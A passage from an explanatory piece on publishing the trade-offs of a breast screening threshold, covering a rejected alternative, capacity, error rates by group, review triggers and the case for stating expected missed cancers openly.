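| Rejected alternative | Threshold A, which finds 80 more cases with 2,976 more false positives, or 37 per case |
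| Capacity | 3,616 appointments, enough for B; the committee would reject A even with more |
| Groups | Both error rates by age, ethnicity and breast density, with the number of cases in each |
| Personal choice | Anyone may ask for a higher threshold |
| Review | After any software or machine update, if flags change by a fifth, and when interval cancers are known |

The rejected alternative is the most useful entry because it shows what the exchange rate means in practice and lets readers disagree with it. The line on capacity shows whether the committee thinks more tests would do too little good or would like to offer them but can't.

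Publishing the expected number of missed cases does not cause a programme to miss more, and a patient who has seen the number is less likely to treat a normal result as proof that she is well. A programme may still be reluctant to publish it, particularly after a scandal like the one in Ireland, because a lawyer could quote the figure of 160 missed cases in court.
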